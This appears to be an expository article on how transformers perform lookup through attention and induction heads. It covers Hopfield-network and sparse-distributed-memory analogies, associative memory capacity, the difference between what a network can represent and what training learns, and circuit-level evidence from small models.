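# How transformers perform lookup: induction heads, attention as content-addressable memory, and why a suitable architecture does not guarantee that training finds the routine

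## Attention as lookup, and the difference between representing and learning it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as text, by letting each position fetch information from other positions. Almost all large language models are transformers. The fetching step, called attention, resembles a search. The network compares a description of the wanted item with a label on every available item and returns the contents of the items that match. Computer scientists call a store that works this way a content-addressable memory, because it finds items by their contents or label rather than by their place in a numbered list.

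The best-studied example of lookup in language models is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. A network whose architecture supports lookup may still not learn it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and training may never reach weights that would carry out the routine, even if they exist. Evidence that a network could perform lookup is therefore not enough to show that it has learned to.

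### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. Attention alone would return the same result for a given query even if the tokens were shuffled, so the paper added to each token's vector a second vector built from sines and cosines of the token's position.

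The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe attention as reading from the streams at earlier positions and writing to the current one. Only attention moves information between positions, so it has to carry anything a later token needs from an earlier one.

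The original transformer was a translation system with two stacks of six layers, one for the source sentence and one for the output. Most current language models keep only the output stack, in which a mask stops each position from attending to later ones.

### What an attention head computes

Each attention step consists of several heads working side by side, eight of them in the original. One head computes

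softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The head first multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by three matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of K, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). A large dot product means a good match. Dividing a dot product by √d gives a score, where d is the length of a query or key, 64 in the original transformer.

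Softmax turns one position's scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted sum of the values. Another learned matrix maps that sum back to full width, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. The query and key matrices, called the QK circuit, determine where a head attends. The value and output matrices, called the OV circuit, determine what it copies from there.

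Dividing by √d is a first small example of the difference between computing and learning. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical dot product between unrelated vectors has a magnitude of around 8. They suspected that a large d makes dot products large enough to push softmax into regions where its gradients, the signals that training follows, almost vanish. Dividing by √d is meant to help training, and a head could compute the same thing without it by using smaller query weights.

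### Content versus numbered address

Take a store with three entries.

| Position | Name | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | red |
| 2 | Ben | green |
| 3 | Cleo | blue |

Suppose a table lists Ana with red at address 1 and Ben with green at address 2. Lookup by address returns green when given the number 2, and lookup by content returns green when given the name "Ben". If we add Dov with yellow at the top, Ana's entry moves to address 2, so lookup by address now returns red, while lookup by content still returns green for "Ben". This difference matters for text because the information a model needs can be any distance back in the document.

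An attention head can look up by content if its keys encode names, its values encode colours and its query encodes the name to find. It can also look up by address if its keys encode positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing such routines directly into a transformer's weights. One recipe gives position j the score 2qj − j², which is highest at j = q, where q is the wanted position. For a token at position 5 to fetch from the previous token, q is 4, and positions 1 to 5 score 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15, so position 4 has the highest score by one point.

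So numbered addressing is a special case of content addressing in which the label is a number. But early experiments with neural memories showed that the two are not equally easy to learn.

### When a soft match behaves like an exact one

A dictionary in a programming language returns one value. An attention head only approximates this kind of lookup, because softmax gives every visible position a nonzero weight and the head therefore returns a blend of values.

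Suppose a query can reach n positions, one of which matches, and the match outscores the other n − 1 by Δ while those others all tie. The tied score cancels out of the softmax, and the weight on the match is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With n = 1000 entries and a score gap of Δ = 5, e^Δ is about 148, and the right entry gets a weight of 148/1147, or about 0.13. That is 148 times the weight of each wrong entry, but there are 999 wrong entries, so the right one contributes only about an eighth of the output. Raising its weight to 0.99 requires e^Δ = 99 × 999, or a Δ of about 11.5. Each hundredfold increase in n adds about 4.6 to the required gap. This growth is slow, but a head with a fixed gap will put less weight on the right entry as its input gets longer, even if that entry gets nearly all the weight in short inputs.

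For comparison, suppose a query and a key are the same random vector of 64 entries, each with variance 1. Their score is about 64/8 = 8. If 999 other keys score zero, the matching key gets a weight of about 0.75. Even a perfect match between vectors of ordinary size is not enough for near-exact lookup, so training has to enlarge the query or key weights.

Real distractors don't all tie, but Yang and colleagues cite a lemma that covers the general case. If the best score leads every other by at least γ, the differences between the softmax weights and perfectly concentrated ones, summed over all positions, are at most 2ne^(−γ). Ties are close to the worst case, since for n = 1000 and γ = 11.5 the bound is 0.020, about the actual error in the example above. The previous-token recipe does much better because its scores fall with the square of the distance. Its one-point lead gives the right position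 a weight of 0.57, and multiplying the queries by ten raises that to 0.9999, however long the input.

Lookup can work with a weight below 0.99. If every value is 0 or 1, a gap of ln(8n), about 9 for a thousand positions, keeps the error within a quarter, and a feed-forward layer can then round the result to the correct bit. Blending is a bigger problem when two entries match equally well, because the head returns the average of their values. If Ben is listed once as green and once as blue, the head can't select one entry over the other unless the keys contain more information, such as position.

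### How attention came to resemble memory access

Attention is three years older than the transformer. Neural translation systems of the time encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, from which a second network generated the translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word. Before producing each output word, their system scored every source vector against its current state, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted sum of the vectors. They called this a soft search.

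On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, replacing the fixed vector with soft search raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Only the fixed-vector system got much worse as sentences grew longer. That fits the idea that storage was the bottleneck and that retrieving the relevant part on demand relieved it.

A month later, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) made the memory explicit by attaching a matrix of memory rows to a neural network that could read from it and write to it. For a content-based read, the network emits a key, compares it with every row, multiplies the similarities by a strength factor, which widens the gap Δ, and applies a softmax. The paper related this to Hopfield networks, an associative memory from 1982. The network could also address memory by location, shifting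 its focus from one row to the next.

Graves and colleagues observed that content-based addressing is strictly more general than location-based addressing, since a row's contents can include its location. Although this made the shift operation redundant in principle, building it in "proved essential for some forms of generalisation" in their experiments. Evidently, training didn't make good use of location information just because the architecture could express it through content.

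One task was associative recall. The network received a list of two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors. It was then shown one of those items again and had to output the item that followed it in the list. The memory-equipped network reached near-zero error within about 30,000 training sequences. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network that keeps the past in an internal state of fixed size, had not done so after a million.

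The network's reads and writes showed how it performed the task. At the end of each item, it stored a compressed summary of that item. When the query came, it computed the same summary again, found the stored copy by content, and shifted one row along to reach the next item. This routine closely resembles what an induction head does, although a transformer has no built-in shift and must get the same effect another way.

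*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) dropped the weighted sum and used the attention weights themselves as the output. The network's answer is a position in the input, which suits problems whose possible answers are elements of the input. One such problem was finding the convex hull, which means listing the points on the outer boundary of a set of points in a plane. With 50 points, an LSTM produced the exact hull in 1.9% of cases, an LSTM with ordinary attention in 38.9%, and the pointer network in 72.6%.

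The pointing mechanism accepts inputs of any length, but the learned solution often failed on inputs longer than those used in training. After training on 5 to 50 points, Vinyals and colleagues' network found the exact hull for 50.3% of sets of 100 points and 1.3% of sets of 500, though its polygons for 500 points still covered 99.2% of the correct area. Unlike a pointer network, an ordinary attention head passes on only the blended value, so the source of the information is available to later layers only if the value encodes it.

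In both the translation system and the Neural Turing Machine, one vector served as both label and contents. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) separated them. Its model matches a question against keys and returns the values paired with them, so designers can make the key resemble the question and the value resemble the answer. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) similarly gave each memory cell a learned address vector alongside its contents. The transformer adopted keys and values, and computes them and the queries from the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues still wrote of "memory keys and values" when describing how the output stack draws on the source sentence. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) continues work on the Neural Turing Machine and keeps both of its ways of addressing.

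### Representable and learned

A routine is representable by an architecture if some setting of its weights computes the routine. Whether such weights exist can depend on the architecture's depth (the number of layers) and width (the dimension of the vectors they work on). For lookup by position, the width needed depends on how positions are encoded. If every position has its own coordinate, the width must grow in proportion to the longest input length, N. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives recipes that use nearly perpendicular vectors instead, which reduces the width to something proportional to log N. The 2qj − j² scheme needs only a handful of coordinates, but its position numbers grow very large.

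A routine counts as learned if training, from a stated initialization and on stated data, reaches weights that compute it. The initialization is the set of values that the weights have before the first step. These are usually small random numbers; Vinyals and colleagues drew theirs uniformly between −0.08 and 0.08. An optimizer then repeatedly changes the weights, each time in a direction that should reduce the error on the training data.

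Many different settings of a model's weights often fit the training data equally well. An architecture and training method tend to reach some of these settings and not others, and this tendency is called their inductive bias. A setting that fits the training data but fails where the intended routine would succeed is called a shortcut.

A failed training run doesn't by itself show whether the network was unable to compute the routine or the optimizer failed to find it. For example, the LSTM failed to learn associative recall in a million sequences. Its fixed-size state may have been too small to hold the list. It's also possible that adequate weights existed but training never came near them, or would have reached them after two million sequences. Graves and colleagues note that recurrent networks can in principle simulate any procedure if properly wired, but this doesn't tell us whether a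 particular network of limited size can. On another task, they were surprised by how well the LSTM did, and suggested that shorter sequences and a larger network were the likely reasons. That would point to capacity, but sequence length and network size changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

Nor does the success of the memory-equipped network settle the matter, because it had a different architecture. A clear case of learning failure needs three findings:

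1. The routine is representable by a network of that size.
2. Ordinary training of that network misses it.
3. Training the same network finds it after a change to the initialization, the data or the optimizer, and to nothing else.

The first is useful even when we have the third, because success on a test set shows only that the weights work on inputs like those in the test, whereas a construction or proof covers every input up to a stated length. The third is useful too, because constructions often describe a slightly idealized transformer. Many of those that Yang and colleagues collect are exact only under hard attention, which puts all the weight on the top-scoring positions, and some leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that real transformers include. If a trained transformer fails, the idealization could be at fault. Getting the same network to succeed under different training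 rules that out.

Low training error does not show that a network has learned a general procedure. In a copying task, the LSTM of Graves and colleagues was trained on sequences of up to 20 vectors. It reproduced those lengths almost perfectly but broke down on slightly longer ones. Attention weights suggest what a head does, but they are not sufficient evidence, because a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes very little, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Better evidence comes from interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much the prediction changes. Activation patching replaces that output with the same component's output on a different input, to test whether the information it carries causes the prediction.

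## What associative-memory mathematics shows about attention

Later work made Graves and colleagues' comparison with Hopfield networks mathematically precise. With the right energy function, one update of a Hopfield-type network uses the same formula as an attention head, so theorems about memory capacity can be applied to attention. But the equivalence holds for any weights, including random ones, so we can infer only a limited amount about a trained head from it.

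### The classical Hopfield network

A classical Hopfield network stores N patterns, each a list of d entries that are +1 or −1. To recall a pattern, the user sets the network's state to a damaged copy of it and lets the network repair the damage. All the patterns x₁, …, x_N share one d × d weight matrix,

W = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

where xxᵀ, the outer product of x with itself, is the table of all products of two of its entries. Each update replaces the state q with sign(Wq). Since Wq equals Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ·q), every pattern contributes a copy of itself, scaled by how well it matches q, and the sign function rounds the total back to +1s and −1s.

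*Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) describes these updates as minimizing an energy, E(q) = −½qᵀWq, which equals −½Σᵢ(xᵢ·q)². *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) gives the usual picture, a landscape where each memory is the bottom of a valley and the state moves downhill into the nearest one.

The valleys interfere with each other when there are too many of them. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network with d units holds about 0.138d random patterns if small errors are acceptable, or about 14 patterns for 100 units. Making good matches count for much more than mediocre ones increases this capacity. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square in the energy with an nth power, which made the capacity proportional to dⁿ⁻¹. A year later, Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential and reached 2^(d/2)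 patterns. At that limit, however, the network can no longer repair damaged patterns, because the region around each pattern from which it recovers shrinks to nothing.

### How one update becomes attention

Ramsauer and colleagues carried the exponential version over to vectors of ordinary real numbers. Let the columns of X be the stored patterns and ξ the current state. Leaving out constants, their energy is

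E(ξ) = ½ξᵀξ − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ)

The first term keeps the state from growing without limit. The second lowers the energy when ξ matches a stored pattern, and the positive number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The gradient of E is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ), so a gradient step of size 1 replaces ξ with

ξ′ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

This step can't raise the energy, although a step that large normally could by overshooting. The second term, with its minus sign, is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at ξ. Replacing the term with that tangent gives an upper bound that equals the energy at ξ and has its minimum at ξ′.

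If ξ is a query, the columns of X are keys, and β is 1/√d, the softmax gives the weights of an attention head. The update returns a weighted sum of keys, whereas a head returns a weighted sum of values. Ramsauer and colleagues first multiply the result by another matrix, which makes each value a linear function of its key, and then allow any value matrix.

A Hopfield update produces the same kind of thing it takes as input, so the network can use each output as the next query and repeat until the state settles. The convergence theorems are about this repetition. An attention head that matches "Ben" and returns "green" can't repeat its lookup this way, because green is not a name, and the next layer applies different weights anyway. Only the matching step and a single update carry over to attention. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) narrows the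 link further by showing that self-attention coincides only with the adiabatic limit of a more general modern Hopfield network, in which some of the network's variables settle instantly.

### Averaging, retrieval and capacity

If the stored patterns are x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x₃ = (−1, 0), and the query is ξ = (0.9, 0.2), their dot products with ξ are 0.9, 0.7 and −0.9. So x₁ matches the query best, followed closely by x₂.

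| β | Weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Result ξ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.30 | (0.27, 0.28) |
| 3 | 0.64, 0.35, 0.003 | (0.85, 0.28) |
| 30 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | (1.00, 0.00) |

At β = 0.1 the result is close to the mean of all three patterns, (0.20, 0.27). At β = 30 the update retrieves x₁. At β = 3 it mixes the two similar patterns, and repeating the update moves the state toward their midpoint, (0.8, 0.4), which matches neither pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues call this kind of fixed point a metastable state. If the three patterns were keys for red, green and blue, a head with β = 3 would return a blend of about two parts red to one part green.

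Retrieval therefore depends on how far apart the patterns are. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as

Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − max over j ≠ i of xᵢ·xⱼ

which is the score gap for a query identical to the pattern. If the query starts close enough to xᵢ, one update brings it to within a constant times (N − 1)exp(−βΔᵢ) of the pattern. This is the same exponential dependence on the gap as in the softmax lemma that Yang and colleagues cite. In the example, x₁ has a separation of only 0.4, so it takes a large β to isolate it.

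Their capacity theorem counts a pattern as stored if every state in some ball around it converges to a single point in that ball, and if no two patterns' balls overlap. For random patterns on a sphere, with probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends mainly on β and the length of the patterns. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so randomness supplies the separation that retrieval needs.

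A storage capacity that is exponential in d can be small or large, depending on β and the size of the entries. With d = 64, p = 0.001, entries of variance about 1, and β = 1/8 as in the original transformer, the theorem's condition on c fails, so it guarantees nothing. If β times the squared entry size rises from 1/8 to 1, the formula guarantees about 5 patterns, and at 9 it guarantees about 1.7 million. These are lower bounds, so a head may do better. But training determines the size of its queries and keys, so the architecture alone settles very little about how many items it can tell apart. Learned keys also aren't random. Two words with similar meanings may well have similar keys, which makes their separation small.

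### Sparse Distributed Memory

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) linked attention to a different model, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988 as an account of how neurons might store memories. In Sparse Distributed Memory, every pattern has an address and a content, which correspond to a key and a value in attention. Both are binary vectors of length n. Bricken and Pehlevan call the content a "pointer" because it can be the address of another pattern. For example, a memory of the alphabet could store b at address a and c at address b.

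The memory consists of many cells at fixed random addresses. Writing a pattern adds its content to every cell within distance r of its address, where the distance between two binary vectors is the number of entries in which they differ. Reading adds up the contents of all cells within r of the query, then takes a majority vote at each entry. A pattern's influence on the answer is proportional to the number of cells within r of both its address and the query. This number shrinks roughly exponentially as the distance between the address and the query grows. When normalized, these counts are close to softmax weights, so a read approximates an attention step.

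The approximation holds only if queries and keys have length 1, so that their dot product depends only on the angle between them, and β suits the chosen radius. Even then, softmax weights never reach zero, whereas the overlap is zero beyond a distance of 2r. Ordinary transformers don't fix the length of queries and keys, though layer normalization has a similar effect.

One variant, Query-Key Normalization, fixes the length of queries and keys and learns β during training. Bricken and Pehlevan examined its heads on five translation tasks and found β values between 10 and 25. For n = 64, the best radius is 5 for holding the most memories, 11 for the cleanest signal and 15 for tolerating a noisy query. The learned values fell among the β values that correspond to these radii. This is fairly weak support, because those reference values are far apart and deriving them assumes random patterns,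 as the paper acknowledges.

Sharp retrieval was possible at the learned values of β. If the matching key points in the same direction as the query and 999 other keys are perpendicular to it, β = 10 puts about 0.96 of the weight on the match. The β values alone don't show whether any of those heads had such keys.

### Associations stored in weights

So far the stored items have been vectors computed from the current input, which disappear when the input does. But a language model can also name the capital of France with no document to consult, so its weights must hold that association. The simplest model of this is a matrix like Hopfield's, except that each key kᵢ now goes with a different vector vᵢ:

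W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by a key reads it out:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

The first term is the wanted value and the second is interference. With the three patterns from the table as keys, k₁ has dot products of 0.6 and −1 with the others, so the readout is v₁ + 0.6v₂ − v₃. A softmax with a large β would suppress the unwanted values, but a matrix product doesn't include a softmax. Bietti and colleagues' *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) uses matrices of this kind to analyse how an induction head forms during training.

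Perpendicular keys remove the interference, but only d of them fit in d dimensions. Random keys allow many more associations if the network only has to pick the right value from a list, not reconstruct it exactly. If all keys and values are random vectors of length about 1, and each candidate value is scored by its dot product with the readout, the right value scores about 1. Most stored associations add an amount of order 1/d to a wrong value's score, with random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/d. The right value therefore scores highest until N approaches d², apart from logarithmic factors. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limits of d for perpendicular embeddings and about d² for random ones.

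They then ask how much of this capacity training uses. They start from W = 0 and assume that the i-th most common association appears with frequency proportional to i^(−α), where α is greater than 1, much as word frequencies fall off in text. The first gradient step is then roughly proportional to Σᵢ pᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is the frequency of association i. Gradient descent therefore builds an outer-product memory, but it weights each association by its frequency, so common associations overwhelm rare ones.

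With a large enough batch, one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, recovers about the d^(1/(2α)) most common associations. One step of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strong and weak directions in the gradient, recovers about d^(1+1/(2α)). For d = 1000 and α = 1.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, SGD recovers 10 associations and Muon recovers 10,000, in a matrix that can store about a million. The matrix, starting point and data are the same in both cases. In a simplified analysis of many steps, the gap narrows and both methods eventually approach the d² limit. With small batches, Muon has no advantage even at the first step.

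Storing associations more densely also takes more training data. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that must find a marked token in a sequence and recall its label. With random embeddings, a smaller dimension allows more storage per parameter but makes the task harder to learn from a given number of examples. For short sequences, their three-step training procedure could reach the best possible capacity with close to the minimum number of examples. Long sequences required a larger network or more data. They also proved a lower bound with a similar trade-off for any method that uses only gradient information from the untrained network.

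Both analyses fix the embeddings at random values, whereas real models learn theirs. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that learning the embeddings can change where a model stores facts. For N subjects with R relations each, such as birthplace and occupation, they construct subject embeddings that already contain all R answers. The embedding dimension then needs to grow only as R log N, and the feed-forward network selects the answer for the queried relation. The total number of parameters is similar because the facts have moved into the embedding table.

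Gradient descent found solutions of this kind in their synthetic experiments. To check the feed-forward network's role, they froze it and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a new set of facts. It answered correctly without retraining, which a network that had stored the old facts in its weights could not have done. This network had therefore not learned to act as a table of keys and values, although feed-forward networks can do so and many researchers describe them that way.

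### What the identity says about a trained head

Attention has the form of a Hopfield memory update whatever the weights are. Even a head with random initial weights performs this update, on keys that don't yet label anything useful. The equivalence is therefore not evidence that a trained head has learned to store and retrieve items.

Ramsauer and colleagues surveyed the attention heads in BERT, a language model whose positions can attend in both directions, and found that heads using the same formula behaved quite differently. For each head, they counted how many tokens made up 90% of the attention weight. Many heads in the first layer spread their attention over more than half the input. The paper suggested replacing these heads with fixed bell-shaped weights over positions, which would ignore content. Heads with concentrated attention were common in the middle layers, but a head counted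 as concentrated if it typically needed no more than a thirty-second of the input, or 16 tokens out of 512, so some of these heads may still have been blending several items.

The paper also tracked a smaller BERT during training. Many middle-layer heads switched to concentrated attention after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply. This raises the question of whether the switch was functionally important or an artefact. The timing alone isn't enough to answer it, and the Hopfield formula doesn't help because it described those heads equally well before and after the switch.

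*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) gives a clear example of a trained head that performs a memory update without retrieving a memory. Each prompt contained 500 clean vectors, for example points on a randomly oriented sphere, followed by a noisy copy of another point that was not among the 500. The network had to recover the clean version of that point. Training from random weights produced query-key and value matrices close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the head performed one step of descent on a Hopfield-type energy, starting from the noisy point.

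This works for a statistical reason. Suppose all clean points have the same length and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate. Given a noisy point y, the probability that a point x was the original is proportional to exp(x·y/σ²). The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible originals, weighted by these probabilities. If we treat the context vectors as a sample of the possible originals, our estimate of this average is X softmax(Xᵀy/σ²), which is the Hopfield update with β = 1/σ².

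The head is therefore estimating a new point from a sample. Returning the nearest stored vector would give a worse estimate. Repeating the update can also give a worse estimate, because the state may converge to an energy minimum largely unrelated to the query. The repeated update at β = 3 in the three-pattern example loses information in the same way.

The Hopfield account is still useful because it identifies quantities worth measuring, such as the separation between keys and the sharpness of the softmax. But a head that puts 99% of its weight on one token could be matching a name, or it could be attending to the previous token regardless of its content. Telling these apart requires reading the head's QK and OV circuits.

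## The induction circuit as read from the weights of small models

A transformer with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward networks is simple enough to understand directly from its weights. Multiplying its weight matrices gives tables showing, for each pair of tokens, how strongly one attends to the other and how this changes the prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) computed these tables for small language models and found the induction circuit in the two-layer ones. Most of the models had 12 heads per layer, queries and keys of length 64, and a residual stream of width 768.

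### A head as two matrices

Let xᵢ be the residual-stream vector at position i. Leaving out the division by √d, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Only the product W_QK affects attention, so we don't have to interpret queries and keys separately. If the head at position i attends to position j, it adds W_OV xⱼ, scaled by the attention weight, to the residual stream at position i. Here W_OV = W_O W_V is the product of the output and value matrices.

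Two more matrices connect W_QK and W_OV to tokens. The embedding W_E turns a token into a vector, and the unembedding W_U turns the final vector into logits, one number per vocabulary token, which a softmax converts to probabilities. In a one-layer model, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E therefore gives the content-based attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives how much attending to each token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each product has about 2.5 billion entries.

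The largest entries in the one-layer models mostly showed copying. By a measure explained below, 10 of the 12 heads in one model raised the probability of whatever token they attended to, and they attended to tokens that could plausibly come next. This is a crude kind of lookup. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of the mistaken "keep … in bay", because separate tables determine where it attends and what it predicts.

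A one-layer head also has no good way to use the order of tokens in the current text. At a second occurrence of A, it can favour tokens that often followed A in the training data. But the key at B is computed from B and its position alone, so it contains no record that A came just before B here. (Later proofs show that a single layer would have to be very large to get round this.)

### One sequence through two layers

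Given the sequence A B C A, the circuit should predict B. A special start token occupies position 0, as in Elhage and colleagues' models. Let s, a, b and c be the embeddings of the start token, A, B and C, and let P be the W_OV matrix of a previous-token head in the first layer.

The previous-token head's QK circuit matches on position and ignores content. At position 2, the head attends to position 1, reads a, and adds Pa to the stream at B. It does the same at every other position. If it works perfectly and we ignore the other first-layer heads, the streams now contain the following.

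| Position | Token | Vector after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | s + Ps |
| 1 | A | a + Ps |
| 2 | B | b + Pa |
| 3 | C | c + Pb |
| 4 | A | a + Pc |

Each position now holds its own token and a transformed copy of the one before it. The induction head in the second layer has its own W_QK and W_OV. At position 4 its query is W_Q(a + Pc), and at position 2 its key is W_K(b + Pa). Their dot product has four parts:

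aᵀW_QK b + aᵀW_QK Pa + cᵀPᵀW_QK b + cᵀPᵀW_QK Pa

The term that matters is aᵀW_QK Pa, which compares the current token with the token before position 2, both of which are A. For position 3, the corresponding term is aᵀW_QK Pb, which compares A with B. So the head will attend to position 2 if W_QK P gives high scores to identical tokens and low scores to different ones. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E, which contains the scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, should therefore have large entries on its diagonal. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output helps to form the key.

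Suppose position 2 gets a score of 5 and the other four visible positions get 0. Position 2 then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 0.97, of the attention. The head copies from it by adding 0.97 × W_OV(b + Pa) to the stream at position 4. W_U turns the W_OV b part into a higher logit for B. If full attention to B would raise that logit by 4, the head raises it by 3.9, which multiplies the odds of B by about 49. This would raise a probability of 1% to 33%.

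The other part of the output, W_OV Pa, has passed through the value matrices of two heads, which is called V-composition. Elhage and colleagues removed all such terms from a two-layer model, holding its attention patterns fixed, and the loss (the average prediction error) changed little. This test leaves K-composition intact because it acts through the attention patterns.

These steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are, so the circuit is a general procedure. In practice, its generality is limited because each head passes information through only 64 dimensions. W_U W_OV W_E therefore has rank at most 64 and can't map 50,000 tokens fully independently. Attending to B will also tend to raise the logits of some tokens with embeddings similar to B's.

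### Prefix matching and copying

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the token that would come next if the repetition continued (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Random tokens are useful because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help to predict them.

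Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, give a formula for each property. For prefix matching, they mark every earlier position s whose preceding token is the same as the current token. The score is the share of the head's total attention that falls on marked positions, from 0 to 1. In A B C A, only position 2 counts as a match for the second A. Their copying score uses the weights instead of the attention pattern. It is

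Σ λₖ / Σ |λₖ|

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the copying table M = W_U W_OV W_E, and it ranges from −1 to 1. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the head with the best matching score got 0.96 for matching and 0.53 for copying.

An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely to be an accident. Elhage and colleagues used this test to count copying heads in the one-layer model.

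But the score is effectively an average over tokens. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry of M is a token's effect on its own logit. The total can be positive even if many tokens lower their own logits. Here is a small example with a two-word vocabulary.

| | Effect on logit of "red" | Effect on logit of "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to "red" | −1 | +3 |
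| Attending to "blue" | −2 | +4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet this head predicts "blue" whatever it attends to. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not proof. They also checked the diagonal and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and the results agreed with the eigenvalues.

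Positive OV eigenvalues also don't show where a head attends. A head that always copied the previous token would score as well as an induction head. So Elhage and colleagues applied the same test to the matching table, W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E. In their two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

Selecting these heads for their strong K-composition did not guarantee this result. The measure of strength depends only on the size of W_QK P, and a large matrix could have matched each token with unrelated ones. It also does not measure whether the OV table copies. In a behavioural test, the same heads were given a random sequence three times over, and they attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, although the model's training text was nothing like this.

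### How much of a trained head the circuit explains

Elhage and colleagues initially reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model composed significantly with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. This was partly an artefact of a bug in their matrix library, which made the diagram measure how far an induction head's query overlapped with the space that a first-layer head writes to. The induction circuit requires this overlap, so the diagram highlighted that circuit and hid most other composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also composed with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

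In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research tested the simple circuit in a different two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. Causal scrubbing starts with a hypothesis about which connections matter and replaces the activations passing through every other connection with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should not get worse.

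After tokens for which induction is generally useful, the loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated text. Each percentage below is the share of that 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovered.

| Inputs to the induction heads that come from the real text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the token embedding, for the value | 90% |
| Only the previous-token head's copy of the previous token, for the key | 79% |
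| Only the token embedding, for the query | 51% |
| All three restrictions at once (the simple circuit) | 35% |
| Adding the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the unrelated text | 62% |
| Also allowing the last three tokens for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also using the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and three others | 91% |

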